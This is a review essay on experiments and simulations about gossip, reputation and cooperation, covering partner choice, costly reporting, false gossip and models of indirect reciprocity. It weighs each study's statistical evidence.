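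Contributions were higher in the competitive treatment in both blocks of ten rounds (p = 0.03 and 0.003), and they did not decline toward the end as they usually do. Giardini and colleagues conclude that the chance to be selected increased cooperation. But leaders chose their groups in both treatments, so the experiment had no condition without selection. It shows that people contributed more when it mattered more which group they joined. The higher contributions in the last game are even weaker evidence about reputation, because a group in the competitive treatment had to contribute more than its rival to receive anything. The tests for the earlier rounds also treat individuals as independent, although they had played in fixed groups.

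Being selected was also worth fairly little. Contributing all 50 points in a group of four cost a player 31 points after the return, so doing it six times cost about 187. Nobody could earn more than 181 points, or 1.81 euros, in the last game. A place in the better group could therefore make up for only a few generous rounds, although players may also have contributed to encourage their current partners.

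In the competitive treatment, more generous players sent a larger share of truthful messages. The slope that Giardini and colleagues report implies that a player who contributed 20 points more per round had a share about 13 percentage points higher. In the other treatment, the difference was about 6 percentage points and not significant. They reason that a generous player benefits when leaders can tell who has been generous, while a free rider benefits from confusion. This is plausible, but the two slopes do not clearly differ (p is about 0.27), so it is uncertain whether competition made generous players more honest. The evidence is somewhat stronger for false messages, which generous players sent less often only in the competitive treatment, and the difference between treatments is borderline significant.

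### When the chance to be chosen added little

A larger experiment did not reproduce Barclay and Willer's result. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) gave 902 people on Mechanical Turk 50 cents each. Depending on the condition, they could spend up to 45 cents to help someone who had received an unfair share in a dictator game or to punish the dictator. A bystander then played a trust game with one of two such people. The bystander either knew nothing about what the two had done, knew but could not choose between them, or knew and could choose.

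People spent about 5 cents more when the bystander would know, and 8 cents more when the bystander could also choose. The 3-cent difference between these conditions was not significant (p = 0.19), and the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of roughly 7 cents.

They had a good financial reason to compete, at least in the helping condition. When the two candidates had spent different amounts on helping, bystanders chose the more generous one 63 times out of 65. Bystanders sent an average of 18 cents, which the experimenters tripled to 54. Trustees kept about two thirds of what they received, so being chosen was worth about 36 cents. Anyone who foresaw this should have tried hard to outspend the rival, but most people evidently did not.

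Batistoni and colleagues suggest that the reward was too uncertain. The bystander here might send nothing, whereas the chosen person in Barclay and Willer's experiment received new money to play with. About a third of the helpers and punishers also failed at least one question about their rules, although excluding them did not change the result. People may need a concrete prospect of being chosen before they compete for it, much as Capraro and colleagues argued that consequences must be evident.

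Partner choice also works poorly if cooperators cannot turn people away. In simulations from *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014), cooperation lasted when every member had to approve each newcomer, but not when anyone could join a group. Cinyabuguma and colleagues mention a 1999 experiment in which people could join any group they liked. Cooperative players could not keep free riders out, and the groups sustained little cooperation.

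### Does the threat of rejection work in the same way?

A partner can also refuse a single deal. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. In *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Wu, Balliet, Kou and Van Lange had 80 students divide 100 units in either this game or a dictator game. Half of them knew that the recipient's ratings would reach their partner in a later trust game.

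Students gave an average of 53 units when the recipient could gossip and 43 when the recipient could not (p = 0.04). They gave 52 when the recipient could reject the offer and 45 when the recipient had to accept it (p = 0.11). The two increases, of 10 and 7 units, are each uncertain by about 9 units either way, which is too imprecise to conclude that gossip increased giving and the option to reject did not. The researchers suspect that the sample was too small.

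Gossip raised giving even though the ratings had little influence on the next player. The correlation between a student's ratings and the amount the investor then sent was 0.05. With only 40 pairs, however, the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

The more surprising result came in the trust game, where the students then decided how much to return to the investor. Among those who had faced gossip, former dictators returned 39 per cent and former proposers 23 per cent. Without gossip, both groups returned 33 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that a proposer who gives generously to avoid rejection may then use the resulting good reputation to exploit the next partner. This is possible, but the finding needs a larger replication, because each of the four averages comes from only 20 people and the researchers did not assign sessions to the conditions at random.

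An offer close to half protects a proposer from rejection, but no fixed contribution protects a person from exclusion. A responder who rejects 40 units gives up 40 to take 60 from the proposer, and few people will do that, so offering more than about half brings no further protection. The students already gave 41 units as dictators without gossip, so the threat of rejection could change little, and responders rejected only one offer out of 40. With exclusion, a contribution of 6 points may be enough in one group and the lowest in the next.

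The people who act on the decision are also different. A responder judges an offer made to them and can take away only the money in that deal. In Feinberg and colleagues' experiment, strangers could exclude a player from the next round because of how that player had treated somebody else. Treating one group well therefore protected a player's income in the next. A proposer has no such reason to be generous once the responder is satisfied.

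## How honest, accurate and willing must gossipers be?

In Feinberg and colleagues' experiment, voters knew their new partners only through notes that others had written. A free rider whom nobody wrote about was safe from exclusion, and a false note could have cost a generous player a round's earnings. Notes were free to send and players had little to gain from lying, but in other settings people may not bother to report what they saw, or may have reasons to mislead.

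### Reporting for less than a penny

Nesterov and Kenju Kamei tested how the cost of reporting affects people's willingness to report. At the University of York, 360 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with a randomly drawn partner each round and a 5 per cent chance after every round that the game would end. Cooperating cost a player 5 points and gave the partner 20. In four of the five treatments, players could then report what their partner had done. The software accepted only true reports, so the experiment measured willingness separately from honesty.

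Reports were either free or cost one point, about two thirds of a penny. They reached either the partner's next partner alone or, through a lasting record, everyone the partner met later.

| Who saw the report, and its price | All partners reported | Cooperators reporting defectors | Cooperators reporting cooperators | Defectors reporting defectors | Defectors reporting cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
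| Next partner, free | 72% | 76% | 87% | 58% | 66% |
| Next partner, one point | 21% | 39% | 36% | 8% | 18% |
| All later partners, free | 78% | 79% | 86% | 74% | 58% |
| All later partners, one point | 28% | 56% | 39% | 14% | 18% |

Players cooperated 35 per cent of the time when nobody could report. When reports were free, they cooperated 50 per cent of the time if only the next partner saw the reports and 58 per cent if there was a record. When a report cost a point and reached only the next partner, cooperation was not significantly higher than without reports.

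The rule of indirect reciprocity suggests why. The ratio of cost to benefit here is 5 to 20, so news of a defection has to reach the next partner more than a quarter of the time. Cooperators paid to report defectors 39 per cent of the time, while defectors did so only 8 per cent of the time. These rates would be enough if nearly everybody cooperated. If 40 per cent of a group cooperates, however, only about 20 per cent of defections get reported, which is too few. Reporting at these rates could therefore preserve cooperation in a group that already cooperates without being enough to establish it in one that doesn't.

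A record makes up for scarce reports because earlier reports stay on it. If players report a random 28 per cent of choices, a person's record has about an 81 per cent chance of containing at least one report after five rounds. In groups with costly reports and a record, cooperation rose from one repeated game to the next, and in the second half of the experiment these groups clearly cooperated more than groups without reports. Each treatment had only three or four sessions, though, so the exact differences are uncertain.

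It is not obvious why anyone paid to report. A partner's cooperation is worth 20 points, so reporters recover the cost if a report makes a later partner at least 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate with them. But the report mainly helps whoever meets the target next. Kamei and Putterman (2018), in *Reputation Transmission without Benefit to the Reporter*, had already studied this problem in a game of fixed length. Nesterov draws on their work to suggest that cooperators report partly out of concern for others or as an emotional response. The York results fit this idea best when there was a record, because cooperators then paid more often to expose a defector than to recommend a cooperator.

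### What could a gossiper gain?

The simulation study "Explaining the evolution of gossip" (2024), by Pan, Hsiao, Nau and Gelfand, suggests that gossiping serves the gossiper's own interest, because people behave better toward someone who might talk about them. *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation* (2026), a summary from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, describes the simulation. Agents either gossip or do not, and each follows one of six rules for cooperating. "Opportunists" cooperate only with gossipers. "Exploiters" cooperate only if they believe the partner is hard to exploit, and "virtuous" agents cooperate if they expect the partner to do so. The other three rules are to cooperate always, never, or only with agents who do not gossip.

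In each round, agents play a game in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3. They then gossip and update their strategies. Eventually, about 90 per cent of agents gossip and 78 per cent cooperate. Exploiters make up 57 per cent of the population and opportunists 18 per cent.

Agents benefit from gossiping because each opportunist gives 3 to an agent who gossips and nothing to one who does not. Opportunists make up 18 per cent of the population, so gossiping gains an agent 0.18 × 3 = 0.54 per encounter and is worthwhile if it reduces the agent's payoff by less than that. When the researchers removed this deterrent effect and let gossip only spread information, gossipers did not take over, because gossiping lowered their own payoffs while others used the information.

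This explanation requires people to know who gossips. Players in York met anonymously and could not favour a partner for having reported others, so the model would predict little costly reporting there. Beersma and Van Kleef's participants did know, and they gave away more lottery tickets when the group had a reputation for gossip. But a known gossiper may also face retaliation. The model shows that gossiping can benefit the gossiper overall if enough people respond with good behaviour, but how many real people do so is uncertain.

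### When a fifth of the messages are wrong

Fonseca and Peters (2017), in *Will Any Gossip Do?*, let players write whatever they liked. At the University of Exeter, 288 people played 15 rounds of a trust game in groups of 12. The experimenters multiplied investments by six for some trustees and by three for others. After each round, investors stated what they had sent, what the trustee had returned and which type of trustee it was. In one treatment, this message went to the trustee's next investor. In another, the message went to the experimenter, and the next investor saw the true figures. A control group exchanged no messages.

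About 20 per cent of messages contained something false. Most of these falsehoods were probably deliberate, because investors made about three times as many errors when writing to each other as when writing to the experimenter. Of those who admitted lying, 53 per cent said they had exaggerated bad behaviour to punish a trustee, and only 16 per cent said they had lied to compete with other investors.

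The false messages did no detectable damage to cooperation. By the last third of the game, investors who received gossip sent about as much as those who received true figures, and both groups sent more than the control group. Trustees in both groups returned about twice the share returned in the control group. Yet investors initially gave true figures about two and a half times as much weight as gossip. A good reputation therefore earned trustees less under gossip, though they did not seem to notice the difference.

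In a fourth treatment, each investor had a 50 per cent chance of receiving a message meant for somebody else, and everyone knew this. Trustees returned less from the start than they did with ordinary gossip, but still more than without messages. After the first five rounds, investors' trust fell to a level that Fonseca and Peters could not distinguish from the control group's. They write in their abstract that even highly inaccurate gossip produced more trust than no communication, but this result supports the claim only for trustworthiness.

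Trust can thus survive a fair number of lies, but the effect of false gossip depends on more than how common it is. In Fehr and Sutter's experiment, a 20 per cent chance of a mix-up undid most of what gossip had added. Their players knew about that risk, but the trustees in Exeter had to guess how often investors lied. Many of the lies were also still informative, since someone who exaggerates a trustee's selfishness warns the next investor, whereas a message about the wrong person may mislead them.

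### Lying to rivals

In *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, Peters and Fonseca (2020) gave investors a reason to mislead each other. They recruited 320 people in Queensland to play 20 rounds of a trust game in groups of 16. Half the investors in each group were red and half were blue. In the competitive condition, each investor of the colour that earned more received a bonus of 5 Australian dollars, and the others received none. In the control condition, everyone received 2.50.

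Investors lied in 828 of 3,200 messages, or 26 per cent. Under competition, they lied in 43 per cent of messages to rivals and 20 per cent of messages to their own side. In the control condition, the figures were 19 and 21 per cent. The abstract says lies were twice as frequent under competition, which is true only of messages to rivals. Across all messages, the increase was 63 per cent.

A later correction removed 40 lies from part of the analysis because it was unclear whether they made the trustee look better or worse. 507 of the remaining 788 lies made the trustee look worse. In rounds where the investor had sent money, a gossiper telling a typical lie of this kind reported a return of 3.4 tokens on an investment of 7.9, when the trustee had actually returned 8.7 on 7.2.

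Lies did more harm when they made a trustworthy trustee look untrustworthy, or the reverse, than when they only exaggerated. Peters and Fonseca counted trustees as trustworthy if they returned at least a third of what they received, enough for the investor to break even. In the corrected results, trustworthy trustees earned less after a lie that made them look untrustworthy than after the truth, and so did the investors who believed the lie. Untrustworthy trustees earned more when a lie made them look trustworthy. Trustworthy trustees earned about as much after an exaggeration as after the truth. The next investor lost nothing by the exaggeration in the control condition, but earned less than with the truth under competition.

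Listeners took the gossiper's motives into account. In the control condition, the next investment was 5.2 tokens higher after a message that the trustee had returned half of the money than after a message that the trustee had returned nothing. Under competition, the difference was 3.4 tokens when the message came from the investor's own side and 1.7 tokens when it came from a rival.

Investors who sent anything sent an average of 7 tokens, which the experimenters tripled to 21, so returning half cost the trustee about 10.5. In the control condition, a good message brought in an extra 15.5 tokens after tripling, enough to cover that cost if the trustee kept them. Under competition, it brought in only 7 or 8, so trustees had less incentive to return half. Yet they returned 34 per cent under competition and 37 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

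Peters and Fonseca conclude that inaccuracy is far from a fatal flaw in gossip. But they had not told trustees that investors were competing, and trustees never saw the messages, so they had little chance to discover that honesty was no longer profitable. The experiment shows that gossip can keep working for 20 rounds while its targets overestimate it, but not what would happen if they knew how often competing investors lied.

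### Four notes, three of them about the same person

Even true gossip can mislead if people report only some of what they see. In *Ironic effects of prosocial gossip in driving inaccurate social perceptions*, Grayson, Feinberg and colleagues (2025) reexamined the notes from Feinberg's experiment. In one group, the four players contributed 7, 8, 5 and 0 points. Three of the four notes were about the player who gave nothing, and one praised the player who gave 8. The contributions averaged 5 points, but the amounts in the notes averaged only 2.

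This group was fairly typical. In the first round of the gossip game, players wrote 117 negative notes, 42 positive ones and 24 neutral ones, although 56 players had contributed everything and only 21 had contributed nothing. They wrote 122 notes about whichever of their three partners had contributed least, 51 about the one who had contributed most and 4 about the one in the middle. This bias may help deter free riding, since a free rider can expect someone to write about them.

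Grayson and colleagues then showed the notes to outsiders. The 733 Americans in their analysis read either four notes from one of the original groups, the group's four actual contributions, or nothing. Those who read the notes underestimated the average contribution by 23 per cent. Their guesses were about a fifth lower than those of participants in the other two conditions.

The readers then played one round of the same game with new people. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, reading the notes did not detectably change what they expected from their own group or how much they contributed. Expectations were slightly lower among people who had read gossip, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The notes also described strangers whom the readers would never meet. A player who reads three notes about a free rider in their own next group has a better reason to contribute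 less.

### When a justified refusal looks selfish

A true report can also damage the wrong person if it leaves out the circumstances. Suppose Ann refuses to help Ben, who never helps anyone, and Carol hears only that Ann refused someone. If Carol then refuses to help Ann, Carol may lose her good reputation too.

Most theories of indirect reciprocity avoid the problem by having observers approve of Ann's refusal. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, 2025) reports that real observers were more lukewarm. The researchers collected 1,850 responses in Japan to short stories about restaurant workers. In one story, a popular worker with plenty of time declines to cover a night shift for an unpopular colleague. The 18 versions varied whether the worker agreed to help and whether each of the two had a good reputation, a bad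 one or none. Each participant read one version and rated the worker who had been asked.

The researchers call the three groups of ratings good, neutral and bad. Agreeing to help moved a worker up one level and refusing moved them down one, unless they were already at the top or bottom. Refusing someone with a bad reputation left the worker's own reputation unchanged, while helping them still counted in the worker's favour.

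Nobody rated the same worker before and after the decision, so "unchanged" means that the final rating matched the reputation described in the story. People may also judge a fictional colleague differently from how they act when helping costs money. But if people do judge this way, refusing Ben neither harms nor improves Ann's reputation, and she gains only the money she saves. Someone with a bad reputation can repair it only by helping somebody.

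Yamamoto and colleagues found in simulations that this rule can sustain cooperation but does not guarantee it. Each time one agent helped another, the helper gave up 1 and the recipient gained 3. When 2 per cent of intended help failed and a 2 per cent mutation rate kept introducing other strategies, agents who helped everyone except those with bad reputations took over, and nearly everyone cooperated. With 5 per cent failures and a 1 per cent mutation rate, most agents came to help only those with neutral reputations, and the cooperation rate settled at about a third.

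*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports a similar experiment that also varied group membership. The researchers sorted 604 people in Japan into two groups by which of two painters they preferred. Participants then rated 16 fictional donors from 0 to 100. Donors who refused a generous recipient scored 16 points lower than donors who refused a stingy one. Refusing a stingy recipient again earned a roughly neutral rating.

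This difference was about the same whether the donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group or to the other group. Membership mattered only for donors who had given. Among these, participants preferred donors whose recipient was generous, and this preference was 6 points stronger within their own group than within the other. People seem to judge members of the other group carefully too, at least when the groups mean so little.

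Participants rated someone who had refused a generous person lower than someone who had refused a stingy one, yet they said they would be more willing to give to the first. The researchers had not expected this and have no clear explanation. So even if Ann gets a neutral rating, the next person may still refuse her, although the choice in this experiment was hypothetical.

### How much gossip does agreement take?

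Carol could know all about Ben and still misjudge Ann if she thinks Ben is decent and Ann does not. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) calculate how much gossip a population needs to keep such disagreements from destroying cooperation. In their model, everyone watches each donor deal with one randomly chosen recipient and forms a private opinion of the donor. People then gossip by copying others' opinions.

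They can do this by repeatedly consulting a random peer and adopting that peer's opinion, or by each consulting the same source with probability Q. The two methods are mathematically equivalent once the amounts of gossip are converted.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator, that errors are very rare, and that observers approve only of helping good people and refusing bad ones. A donor then looks good to an observer exactly when the two agree about the recipient. Let r be the share of people who consider a typical person good. Two independent opinions differ with probability 2r(1 − r), and gossip reduces this to a fraction k of what it was, so

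r = 1 − 2kr(1 − r)

Without gossip, k is 1 and r settles at one half. The equation also allows r = 1, but the slightest error moves r away from it. At one half, people help each other only half the time, and a defector looks good as often as anyone else, because half of the people a defector refuses seem to deserve it. Gossip lowers k, and r rises to 1/(2k). When k falls to one half, everyone has a good name.

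A discriminator receives help worth b from a share r of the population and pays c to help the same share, while a defector receives help from a share 1 − r and pays nothing. Discriminators therefore do better if r(b − c) > (1 − r)b, which simplifies to

1 − k > c/(2b)

If b = 2 and c = 1, gossip has to remove at least a quarter of all disagreements. With a single source that each person consults with probability Q, two people both consult it with probability Q² and are then certain to agree, so Q has to be above one half. Far more gossip is needed among peers, because two people come to share an opinion only when they have copied it, directly or through others, from the same person. In a population of 100, everyone would have to consult about 29 peers about each target.

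A shared source is so much more efficient that a public record may be more useful than a lot of private conversation. But the norm in this example is unusually harsh, because it condemns anyone who helps a person with a bad reputation. The Japanese participants did not condemn such helpers, so disagreements would do less damage among them and less gossip might be enough. Kawakatsu and colleagues also find that biased gossip can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

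### Whose motives does the theory take for granted?

Wittek and Giardini (2023) object that the standard account takes the motives of gossipers, listeners and targets for granted. In that account, gossipers pass on what they know, listeners act on it, and targets behave well because they expect both.

The objection is strongest for gossipers. A charge of less than a penny stopped most reporting in York, and a team bonus doubled the rate of lying to rivals in Queensland. The York result gives little support to Wittek and Giardini's own suggestion that people gossip mainly because they enjoy it, since people who enjoyed reporting should have been willing to pay such a small charge. But participants reported by ticking a box about an anonymous partner, which offers few of the pleasures of a conversation.

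Listeners behave more as the standard account predicts when their own money is at stake. The investors in Queensland used the messages and discounted those from rivals. In the Japanese experiment on group membership, where giving was only hypothetical, participants preferred to give to the less deserving donor. So a listener's opinion of someone may not predict how the listener will treat them.

Targets responded to the prospect of gossip, but not because they could accurately foresee its effects. Trustees in Queensland returned about the same amount when a good report had lost half its value. Those in Exeter returned less from the start when the experimenters warned them that half the messages might go astray. In both experiments, trustees acted on what they had been told about the gossip, and 15 or 20 rounds of play did little to correct their behaviour.
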